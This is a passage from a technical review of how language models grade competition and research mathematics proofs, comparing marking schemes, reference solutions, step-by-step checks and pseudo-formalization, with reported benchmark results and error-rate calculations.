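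Their prompt contains many of the conventions a human scheme writer would know. It reserves at least 4 points for the critical steps and at most 3 for routine work. Two checkpoints that fill the same logical gap count only once. The grader applies only the largest deduction, and slips of notation or arithmetic lose no points unless they make the argument invalid. If the official solution allows several approaches, the model writes parallel chains like those above. The model must also treat the official solution as correct and not criticise it.

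Two experts rated the resulting schemes from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (as good as an expert's). On 18 problems, they preferred schemes by Gemini 2.5 Pro to those by o3. In another comparison, on 36 problems, they slightly preferred schemes written without worked examples in the prompt. Both experts gave 35 of the 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. In the finished dataset, ProofBench, the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality.

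The most important fault they reported was giving credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it matters. Another was that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. For Problem 1 of the 2024 USEMO, the model divided the points among the steps of the official solution, whereas Chen's scheme awarded them according to the strength of the bound proved. A solver who proved a weaker bound by another method could earn points under Chen's scheme but none under the model's. The model was given only one solution, which made such attempts hard to predict.

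### Choosing the closest known solution first

One way to reduce this dependence on a single route is to collect several solutions and build the scheme from the one most like the proof under review. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, do this in five stages, each with its own model call. (The first author is Hamed Mahdavi. The "Mahdavi and colleagues" mentioned so far are Sadegh Mahdavi's group, and the name keeps that meaning below.)

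1. The model sorts known solutions to the problem into groups of similar ones.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof under review.
3. It breaks the matching solution into its main ideas and their substeps.
4. It distributes 7 points over the main steps and sets rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by looking for contradictions with the reference solution, and then awards points.

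Only stages 2 and 5 depend on the particular proof. The other stages can run once per problem, which saves money when marking many proofs of the same problem.

The *RefGrader* experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and took the known solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum. One test set contained solutions from MathArena to the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad, without most of those that scored zero. The other had 90 solutions to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the IMO's problems come.

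There were several ways to distribute the points. In one version, the model rated how hard each main idea was to think of, and harder ideas earned more. In another, the proof earned points for reaching intermediate results (milestones) in the same or an equivalent form.

| Grader | MathArena: mean absolute error | MathArena: kappa | Shortlist: mean absolute error | Shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
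| One prompt, no materials | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Five stages, basic version | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Five stages, points by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Five stages, points by milestone | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Five stages, difficulty and milestones | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The reference solution alone helped a little, especially on the Shortlist, but most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Combining difficulty and milestones was worse than using either alone. A likely reason is that an idea's difficulty is specific to one route, while several routes can reach the same milestone.

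On the MathArena solutions, the grader without materials came within one point of the human mark 32% of the time, while always giving the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time. It almost never gave less than 3, even to solutions that made no progress. But graders with and without materials both separated solutions worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well, so the scheme helped mainly in deciding how much an incomplete solution was worth.

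The five-stage graders also used more computation, but averaging repeated marks from the single prompt did not produce a comparable gain. The effect of the scheme is harder to separate from the effect of working in stages. The ProofBench experiments help because they put a ready-made scheme into a single prompt. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) disputes the common assumption that multi-step methods such as debates and ensembles mark competition mathematics better than a single step.

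### What each kind of material adds

Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders on the 435 human-marked proofs in ProofBench. Each model graded with no materials, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the bias in brackets.

| Model | Nothing | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
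| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

A marking scheme brought every model's marks 0.6 to 1.5 points closer to the human marks. A reference solution alone also helped every model, but less. Each grader here used a single prompt, so a scheme helps even when the work is not divided into stages. The gain varies by model, and Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, was still off by more than 3 points with a scheme.

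The materials helped most with grading weak proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3's marks without materials were 1.7 points too high on average, apparently compared with its own marks when it had both materials. On proofs worth 5 to 7, its marks were 0.8 points higher with materials than without. Without materials, o3 therefore understated the difference between weak and strong proofs.

Without materials, o3 graded one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it gave the same proof 1 point because a central inequality fails when certain numbers exceed 1 in absolute value. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error.

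Part of the overmarking may just reflect different conventions for partial credit. The prompt without materials assigns 3 to 4 points to partial progress, but the human markers used 1 to 3. A grader that understood an unfinished proof perfectly could therefore give it a point or two too many by following its instructions. A marking scheme removes this ambiguity even if it doesn't improve the grader's understanding of the mathematics.

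It is less clear whether a reference solution helps once the grader has a scheme. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and the other models did slightly or considerably worse. But the scheme-only prompt told the grader to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt with both materials presented the scheme as guidance. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 both materials and required it to follow the scheme strictly, its error was 1.10, about the same as the 1.07 it had with the scheme alone. Its best result may therefore come more from the flexible instructions than from the reference solution. With both materials, Gemini and o4-mini did better under the strict instructions than under the flexible ones, but still no better than with the scheme alone.

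### When the markers used a different scheme

In the main ProofBench experiment, the grader used the same marking scheme as the human markers. This probably makes the grader look better than it would with a new scheme, because the scheme contains the instructions those markers followed for dividing the points. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the original schemes with new ones, but still gave o3 the reference solution.

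| Materials for o3 | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and original scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Reference solution and new scheme by Gemini | 1.16 | +0.22 |
| Reference solution and new scheme by o3 | 1.20 | +0.02 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | +0.48 |

The new Gemini schemes came from the same model and prompt as the originals, so ordinary variation between two attempts at writing a scheme was enough to raise the error by 0.2 points. For the small theorem, for example, a second writer might regard the factorisation as the main idea and give it 3 points, leaving only 1 for the final inference. Without a cap, D would then earn 6 points instead of 5, even if both markers found the same mistake.

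Adding the original scheme to the reference solution reduced the error by 0.37 points. Adding the new schemes gave a third to a half of that reduction. On these figures, more than half of the benefit came from sharing the markers' own scheme, and the rest came from information that any reasonable scheme would provide. This split is rough because the uncertainty in o3's errors is about ±0.12 and the prompts with and without a scheme also differed in wording.

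Another reason to be cautious about the close agreement is that the human markers could consult an AI-generated judgement before choosing a mark, which may have moved some of their marks towards those of a model.

The *RefGrader* results suggest that a marking scheme can help a grader even when the human markers did not use the same scheme. The experts who marked the Shortlist solutions used a general four-level scale, from incorrect to correct, so there was no problem-specific division of points for the grader to copy. Automatically derived schemes still reduced the grader's error from 1.76 to about 1.2 points.

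### Little gain on some sets of proofs

By contrast, when Mahdavi and colleagues asked for verdicts instead of marks, they found that a scheme brought no significant gain overall. But their results differ considerably between the 429 ProofBench proofs and the 204 competition proofs from MathArena and other sources. The table compares the OPC prompt, whose rules are described above, with and without a scheme.

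| Proofs | Model | Valid proofs accepted: without → with | Precision of acceptance: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | Qwen3-30B | 91% → 85% | 39% → 61% |
| ProofBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 79% → 80% | 74% → 80% |
| MathArena and others | Qwen3-30B | almost 100% → almost 100% | 23% → 24% |
| MathArena and others | GPT-OSS-120B | 99% → almost 100% | 46% → 44% |

On ProofBench, the marking scheme raised Qwen3-30B's error recall, calculated as before, from 60% to 85%, though the model also rejected a few more valid proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, which had already rejected 92% of the flawed proofs, improved to about 94%. On the other set, the scheme made almost no difference to either model, even though both had been accepting many flawed proofs.

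Marking schemes did not reliably help in training either. Mahdavi and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-30B with schemes in its prompts and another without. When each version was tested with the kind of prompt it had trained on, the one with schemes did better on ProofBench, but its precision on the MathArena set was only 40%, against 54% for the one without. The best result on the MathArena set came from a model that trained without schemes and received them only during the test. It accepted 95% of the valid proofs at a precision of 60%.

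Ospanov and colleagues found that providing both a reference solution and a marking scheme helped some models and hurt others. They tested the models on the 48 solutions with planted errors described earlier, with both materials and with neither. The table shows averages over 16 separate attempts.

| Model | Kappa without materials | Kappa with both | Mean absolute error without | Mean absolute error with both |
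|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning mode) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.44 | 3.07 |

When the graders took the most common of 16 marks, materials raised kappa by 0.06 on average. The best kappa was 0.53 without materials. With materials it was higher but still below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-8B often made things up instead of following the reference solution. This does not easily explain the result for Kimi K2.5, which is a large model.

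Another possible explanation is that a grader given a reference solution may look for similarities and overlook the errors. The proofs in this test are edited copies of the reference solutions, so apart from the planted errors they match the reference almost everywhere. The direction of the marking errors fits this explanation. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 marked these proofs too low without materials, but about 1.9 and 1.0 points too high with them, whereas on ProofBench materials lowered the marks.

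Ma and colleagues observed a similar weakness in ProofGrader, their best grader, which uses o3 with a marking scheme and a reference solution. It sometimes gave high marks to solutions that closely followed the scheme's structure but had a false central claim. In its solution to a 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem, for example, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and then concluded that a whole range of values satisfied it. ProofGrader gave too much credit for the orderly argument around this mistake.

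### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A marking scheme may help a grader more with deciding how many points to deduct for an error than with finding the error, which would fit much of the evidence. It would explain why schemes improved marks so much in *RefGrader*, where the grader could already separate complete solutions from incomplete ones but gave the incomplete ones too many points. It would also explain why Mahdavi and colleagues found that schemes did not improve verdicts on a similar set of MathArena proofs. A verdict does not depend on whether a flawed proof deserves 1 point or 4, and a grader that misses the flaw can mark every checkpoint as met. In the same study, GPT-5 accepted proofs with critical errors even when it had a reference solution.

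The division is not sharp. On ProofBench, the scheme did help Qwen3-30B reject flawed proofs, perhaps because the list of required steps exposed missing ones. Mahdavi and colleagues describe the MathArena set as more challenging, so the remaining errors there may lie inside steps that look complete. Proof D has such an error, whereas a proof that left out the final inference would fail to match a checkpoint. This explanation is tentative because the two sets also differ in their schemes and in the models that wrote the proofs.

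A better test would give the same graders the same proofs, with and without a scheme, and score both their marks and their verdicts. The human markers would not see the grader's scheme. The proofs would also need to take varied approaches. The set used by Ospanov and colleagues cannot be used to test whether a scheme or reference solution makes a grader reject unusual valid proofs, because all its proofs come from the reference solutions.

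Stronger models may need less help, but being able to solve a problem does not by itself make the materials unnecessary, evidently because a model can solve it without knowing what the markers will reward. On problems that o3 solved well in the ProofBench experiments, the marks it gave were on average 0.9 points higher with the materials than without them, and on problems it solved badly they were 1.4 points lower.

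### Comparing answers is not checking a proof

Mahdavi and colleagues report one of their largest gains on a set of 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, where the "scheme" was simply the expected answer. Giving graders this answer raised the precision of Qwen3-30B from 60% to 92%, and that of GPT-OSS-120B from 86% to over 99%. The gain has little to do with proofs, because a grader could reject a wrong solution by comparing two numbers.

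The share of wrong-answer solutions that Qwen3-30B accepted fell from about 44% to about 7%, so it still passed some whose answer visibly disagreed with the one in its prompt. GPT-OSS-120B still rejected about half of the solutions with the right answer, so it was not only comparing answers. The test cannot show whether those rejections were justified, because a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

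The same shortcut is available on some proof problems. The reference solution to Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, which is in ProofBench, contains the answer a = b = 1, and the prompts with a reference solution instruct the grader to accept no other. The grader can therefore reject a solution that gives an additional pair just by comparing answers. In such cases, part of the benefit of a reference solution may come from looking up the answer. Comparing answers would not catch the flawed proof that GPT-5 accepted on Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, because that proof reaches the right answer. The polynomial problem at the start of this section has no answer to look up, so a gain on problems like it is better evidence that materials help the grader check the reasoning.

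### Problems without a scheme

All these methods start from a known solution. This is reasonable for olympiads and for training on solved problems, but Ospanov and colleagues point out that it rules out many real uses, such as reviewing the proof of a new theorem. They describe writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution as an open problem.

A marking scheme built from the first proof of a conjecture cannot be used to check that proof, because it would reward exactly the steps the proof contains. If one of those steps were false, a grader following the scheme would award points for the mistake, and the stage in *RefGrader* that looks for contradictions could penalise a later valid proof for disagreeing with it. Someone therefore has to establish by other means that the first proof is valid before a grader can use it as a reference for later proofs.

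## Checking the proof step by step

A step check needs no marking scheme or reference solution, so it also works on proofs of new theorems. A model that misses an error when grading a long proof may detect it when checking only the faulty passage. But each extra check also gives the grader another chance to wrongly flag an error in a valid proof.

### From a proof to a list of verdicts

The designer of a step check has to decide how to split the proof, how much of it to show with each step, how to treat steps that rely on an earlier error, and how to combine the step verdicts into one overall verdict.

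The crudest way to split a proof is to cut it at fixed intervals. Huang and colleagues tried chunks with a maximum number of lines, which takes no extra model call but can separate a claim from its justification. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model mark where to split the proof. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, used the steps into which reasoning models already divide their solutions, and joined any step of fewer than 12 tokens (words or word fragments) to the next one. Smaller steps let the grader focus on less text at a time, but they require more verdicts, any of which can be wrong.

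Most steps make sense only in context. Proof A of the small theorem says that exactly one of its three factors is a multiple of 3. This is true of any three consecutive integers but not of any three integers, so a grader could not judge the sentence on its own. Guo and colleagues therefore show the grader the whole solution. The grader may read later steps to see where the argument is going, but it must judge the current step by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 mini saw only the problem and a single step, it found fewer of the wrong steps than it did with the full solution, and more of its objections were mistaken.

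Proof D shows why the treatment of earlier errors matters. Its last step, which concludes that 6 divides the product, follows from its false sentence about two different factors. One convention marks this step wrong because it rests on an error, while another assumes that earlier steps hold and passes it. If the grader catches the false sentence, D fails under both conventions. If the grader misses it, the stricter convention gives the grader another chance to catch the error at the last step, but only if the grader checks where the premise came from. The more lenient convention shows more clearly where the proof needs repair.

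A grader that judges every step usually accepts the proof only if all of them pass. It can instead stop at the first wrong step, which saves work, but the two methods can reject different proofs because a model's verdicts depend on what it is asked to do. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt that asks for the first wrong step with one that asks for a label on every step, and took the first error from those labels. A flawed proof counted as a success only if the model identified the first wrong step. Labelling every step raised the balanced F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5% to 62.8% and that of GPT-5 from 69.7% to 75.7%, but lowered that of the smaller Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2% to 33.6%. They suggest that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if it is good at judging steps.

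Neither method accounts for whether a faulty step matters to the proof. *LemmaBench* (2026) includes an example in which three models judged the seven steps of one valid proof. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed every step, but GPT-5 failed one for an unjustified clause that the proof never uses. GPT-5 rejected the whole proof, even though its explanation described the main argument as correct.

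### Errors that belong to no single step

Proof C omits the case of remainder 5. Because no step contains the missing calculation, checking each step on its own finds no error before the last line, where the grader has to check whether the listed cases cover every integer.

Pandit and colleagues had experts label proofs step by step and needed a rule for missing cases. If the proof as a whole omitted a case, the experts marked its last step as wrong. If the proof of an intermediate result omitted a case, they marked the step that stated the result as wrong, along with every later step that depended on it.

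This check is easy to lose when a proof is split into chunks. In their whole-proof prompt, Huang and colleagues ask the grader whether the solution derives the conclusion the problem requires. In their chunk prompt, they leave that question out and ask whether the chunk's reasoning is correct, whether the hypotheses of its theorems are met, and whether it relies on unjustified assumptions. A grader could still reject C's last line as bad reasoning, but it has no instruction to count the cases. Huang and colleagues' main method avoids the problem by judging the whole proof first, then splitting it progressively over repeated rounds.

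Circular arguments can also pass a local check. Suppose a proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 says that it is a multiple of 3 because it is a multiple of 6, that it is even because n³ and n are both even or both odd, and that it is therefore a multiple of 6. Each step follows from its premises, but the first premise is the theorem itself. To notice this, the grader has to know which facts the proof has already established. A proof can also consist entirely of true, well-justified lines but prove a different statement from the one in the problem.

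A grader can miss gaps in a proof even when it is shown the whole proof. Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that Seed-OSS-36B overlooked while labelling steps with the full solution in view. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single input and then treated them as identical. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 left a case out of a proof by cases.

### The same model on steps and on whole proofs

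Mahdavi and colleagues compared their two-prompt step check with an overall verdict from the OPC prompt on the 429 ProofBench proofs, using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They combined repeated judgements in the same way as in their comparison of prompts.

They report precision of acceptance, the share of valid proofs accepted and overall accuracy. These three figures are enough to calculate the error recall. Let $\pi$ be the share of valid proofs in the set, $a$ the share of them that the grader accepts, and $p$ its precision. For every valid proof that it accepts, the grader accepts $(1-p)/p$ flawed ones on average. Its mistakes are the valid proofs it rejects and the flawed ones it accepts, so

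$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\left[(1-a) + a\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right].$$

This gives 0.109 = 0.496π for the overall verdict and 0.149 = 0.679π for the step check. Both equations give π ≈ 0.219, which is the source of the earlier figure of 94 valid proofs. The remaining rows of the table follow from this value.

| | Overall verdict | Step check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of acceptance | 73.6% | 89.4% |
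| Valid proofs accepted | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| False rejection rate | 21.5% | 63.6% |
| Error recall (calculated) | 92% | 99% |
| Valid proofs rejected, out of 94 | about 20 | about 60 |
| Flawed proofs accepted, out of 335 | about 26 | about 4 |

The step check caught about 22 more flawed proofs than the overall verdict but rejected about 40 more valid ones. That could still be worthwhile if valid proofs are rare. If only 5% of proofs were valid and the error rates stayed the same, about 61% of the proofs accepted by the step check would be valid, compared with 34% for the overall verdict. However, the 61% estimate is based on only about four flawed proofs that the step check accepted.

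The stricter GIMO prompt has a similar effect without splitting the proof, and the step check falls between the OPC and GIMO prompts in both precision and the share of valid proofs accepted. Much of the step check's effect may therefore come from stricter grading. The experiment gives little reason to think that splitting proofs made the model better at telling valid ones from flawed ones. Mahdavi and colleagues blame the requirement that every step pass and suggest trying other ways to split proofs and combine verdicts.

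The false rejection rate of 64% probably includes some justified objections. The pass mark was 6 out of 7, so some proofs counted as valid contain a small flaw that a careful step check ought to find. Human markers also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their progressive method had rejected but experts had marked as fully correct. In 9 of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the experts had missed, and only 2 were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless.

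Sun tested a stricter kind of step check on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. An overall verdict caught 8 of the 10. The other two stated false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, and the model lacked the knowledge to identify them as false. The step-level agent gives every step a cautious default status, then tries to resolve the steps that remain open. It failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs, though the set is too small to give a reliable rate.

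### How small false alarm rates add up

Suppose that a valid proof has $m$ steps and that the grader wrongly objects to each step with probability $f$. If these false alarms are independent, the probability that all the steps pass is $(1-f)^m$. Under the rule that every step must pass, the false rejection rate is therefore

$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a correct 20-step proof is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with the length of the proof.

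| Steps in the proof | Rejected if f = 1% | Rejected if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |

Mahdavi and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate per step, so the agreement between the rate they measured and the 64% in this example is a coincidence. The calculation still shows that a grader can accept 95% of correct steps and reject most long valid proofs. To match the overall verdict's false rejection rate of 21.5% on a proof of 20 steps, the grader would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% per step.

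Independence is a strong assumption, because the same model judges every step of a proof. A model that tends to reject terse writing or applies a definition incorrectly may wrongly flag many steps of one proof and none of another. The false alarms then fall in fewer proofs, so the false rejection rate is lower than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to cause a false alarm, but a long calculation is more likely to cause one than a line that introduces notation.

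### Human verdicts on every step

Testing the formula requires proofs in which experts have judged each step. Hard2Verify, the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The models had to write their solutions in steps, 1,860 in total. Fifty-two annotators judged the steps in an initial round and three rounds of review. The first grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution.

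The annotators did not give credit for correct work based on an earlier error. If step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. They also marked a step wrong if it cited a theorem without meeting its conditions. Under these rules, 780 steps were wrong, and the reported percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were valid throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

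Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. The language models among them read the whole solution and labelled all its steps in one call, so they judged the steps less separately than in the step check by Mahdavi and colleagues. A solution passed only if all its steps did. The last column of the table, derived from the published averages, shows how often a model both rejected a flawed proof and placed the first error where the annotators did.

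| Model | Correct steps flagged | Valid proofs rejected | Wrong steps flagged | Flawed proofs rejected | First error located (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 14% | 79% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 19% | 79% | 91% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 12% | 62% | 80% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4% | 12% | 46% | 59% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 2% | 44% | 59% | 24% |
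| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 4% |

Solutions average about nine steps. If false alarms on different steps were independent, GPT-5 would reject about 41% of valid proofs of that length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would reject 68%. The actual rates were 14% and 19%. The rule about earlier errors helps explain the gap, because a model that wrongly objects to step 2 must also object to every step that depends on it. Many false alarms can therefore lead to just one rejected proof. Some false alarms also concern correct steps in flawed proofs, so they do not add to the false rejection rate.

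GPT-OSS-120B rejected 12% of the valid proofs here and 64% in the experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues. The two experiments used different proofs and defined a valid proof differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the design of the check. But the gap suggests that labelling every step in one reading can be much less severe than asking about each step in a separate call.

Combining the step judgments into one verdict also makes error detection look better than it is. GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the wrong steps, yet rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs, because one objection is enough to reject a proof. It located the first error in only 107 of those 148. In the other 41, it either missed the first error and objected to a later step, or objected to an earlier step that the annotators considered correct. GPT-5 was right to reject these 41 proofs, but its objections would mislead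 someone trying to repair them.

The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B accepted more than 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Using such a model to check each step adds little, because it rarely rejects any. Older process reward models, which give each step a numerical score instead of a written judgement, also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3% at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark, but only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5% at its low reasoning setting to 74.6% at its high one.

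### An experiment in which step checks helped

Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Mahdavi and colleagues. Their step check, ParaStepVerifier, judges the steps in parallel and accepts a solution only if every step passes. The prompt for each step lists errors to look for, such as guessing from examples, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities. They tested it on solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to 204 problems, of which 58 required a proof and the rest an answer.

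Their score is an F1 for finding flawed solutions, the harmonic mean of error recall and the share of rejections that are correct. They measured the effects of splitting and of the error list separately.

| Grader model | Overall verdict | Steps | Overall verdict with error list | Steps with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
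| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

Splitting alone helped three of the four models but lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the best overall verdicts to begin with. The error list helped every model even without splitting, and it helped three of them more than splitting did. It accounts for nearly all of Gemini's improvement. Part of the full method's gain therefore comes from better instructions, which a grader can follow in a single call.

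The two studies also compute F1 for different classes. One computes it for flawed solutions, which gives little weight to valid proofs when most of the solutions are flawed. Mahdavi and colleagues compute it for valid proofs, and in their experiment the step check lowers it from 76% to 52%. If we calculate the F1 for flawed solutions in the same experiment, it falls only from about 93% to 91%. A method can therefore reject most valid proofs while barely lowering the F1 for flawed solutions.

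The solutions in the study by Guo and colleagues were also short, averaging about five steps, so there were fewer chances for false alarms. Their graders had more room to improve because they were weaker than GPT-OSS-120B, which already rejected 92% of the flawed ProofBench proofs with an overall verdict.

Guo and colleagues report even larger gains on solutions with more than nine steps, where the formula predicts more false rejections. Splitting raised QwQ-32B's score from 66.7% to 85.7%, with the error list in both cases. But the scores in this group are simple fractions such as 2/3, 6/7 and 8/9, which suggests that the group contains only a handful of flawed solutions.

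Step checking has a clearer advantage in cost. ParaStepVerifier running on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83.4% and cost $0.97 for the whole set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3% with overall verdicts and cost $9.32. Splitting the work and giving more detailed instructions let the cheaper model do about as well as the expensive one on this measure.

### Rewriting the proof into parts that stand alone

Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite the proof as modules, instead of splitting it where its text happens to break, as the methods so far do. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. They call this pseudo-formalization because it borrows the modular structure of a formal proof but keeps the natural language. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, provided the dependencies between modules are not circular. Modules can also inherit assumptions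 from a larger result that contains them, so a definition need not be repeated in every lemma.

The method has four stages, all of which use ordinary language models without further training.

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument. A separate check compares the result with the original, and the model gets up to three attempts.
2. The grader judges each module separately. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, and the statements of the results it uses. It assumes that those results are true but must check that their conditions hold.
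3. A model called the calibrator reads all the objections together with the original proof. It decides which ones are real errors and which are trivial or come from the rewriting.
4. The whole process can run several times, and the proof then passes only if every run accepts it.

Rewriting Proof C as modules would make its missing case, r = 5, easier to notice. One module would state that the remainder of n³ − n depends only on the remainder r of n, and another that 6 divides r³ − r for r = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The final module would have to derive the theorem from these two statements, so the grader would see the list of cases next to the claim about every n. This only works if the rewriting model keeps the gap. If the model adds the missing case, the grader will approve an incomplete proof because it saw a corrected version.

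Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. The solution shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but later treats this as proof that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten proof puts the exact earlier result beside the lemma that misuses it, and the grader caught the error.

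The modules also keep each call short, which helps because language models tend to do worse as their input grows. If no premise, conclusion or proof is longer than L characters and no module is more than D levels deep, the text for one call is at most about L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has. The bound does not guarantee accuracy, and it depends on a good rewriting of the proof existing.

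On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a single call in which the model labels all the steps, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. After eight runs, each method had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, it rejected more of the flawed ones, but its rejections were not consistently more accurate.

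They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A single call that saw the rewritten proof, without separate judgements on modules, still did better than the ordinary grader, so the rewriting helps by itself. Removing the calibrator's review of the objections made the method worse than the ordinary grader. This supports the suspicion that simpler step checks go wrong largely because they reject a proof on any objection. Removing the comparison with the original proof did little harm and cut the cost by about a quarter.

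Another variant kept the original steps and judged each one in a separate call with the full solution in view. It needed about as many calls as pseudo-formalization but flagged errors less readily than the ordinary grader. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the ordinary grader found in one run. Mahdavi and colleagues observed the opposite, that step checks were severe. The models, prompts and measures differ, so the strictness of step checks, like that of overall verdicts, may not be fixed.

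Rewriting can also fail before any checking begins. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a related system that rewrites a model's solution as steps of fixed types, then either certifies it or declines to answer. In a diagnostic sample, 52 of 88 completed problems ended in an invalid construction that never reached a judge. On a set of competition problems with known answers, certified solutions matched the answer key more often, by 46 percentage points, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. Because the comparison is with final answers, it does not show how many certified proofs were valid.

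Research papers are a harder test because they are longer and their errors are less obvious. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than an ordinary grader and produced fewer objections that matched no known error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. Some of the unmatched objections may be correct, since the authors disclosed only the errors they knew about.

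A smaller test with more detailed labels used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems from a project called First Proof, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. An objection counted as correct only if it gave both the right place and the right reason. Pseudo-formalization and the ordinary grader both used GPT-5.5 and first checked whether the proof addressed the assigned problem. In a single run, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors and the ordinary grader found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct. Only 3 of the 16 proofs were valid, too few to estimate how often either method would reject a correct research proof.

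## Grading a valid proof that takes a different route

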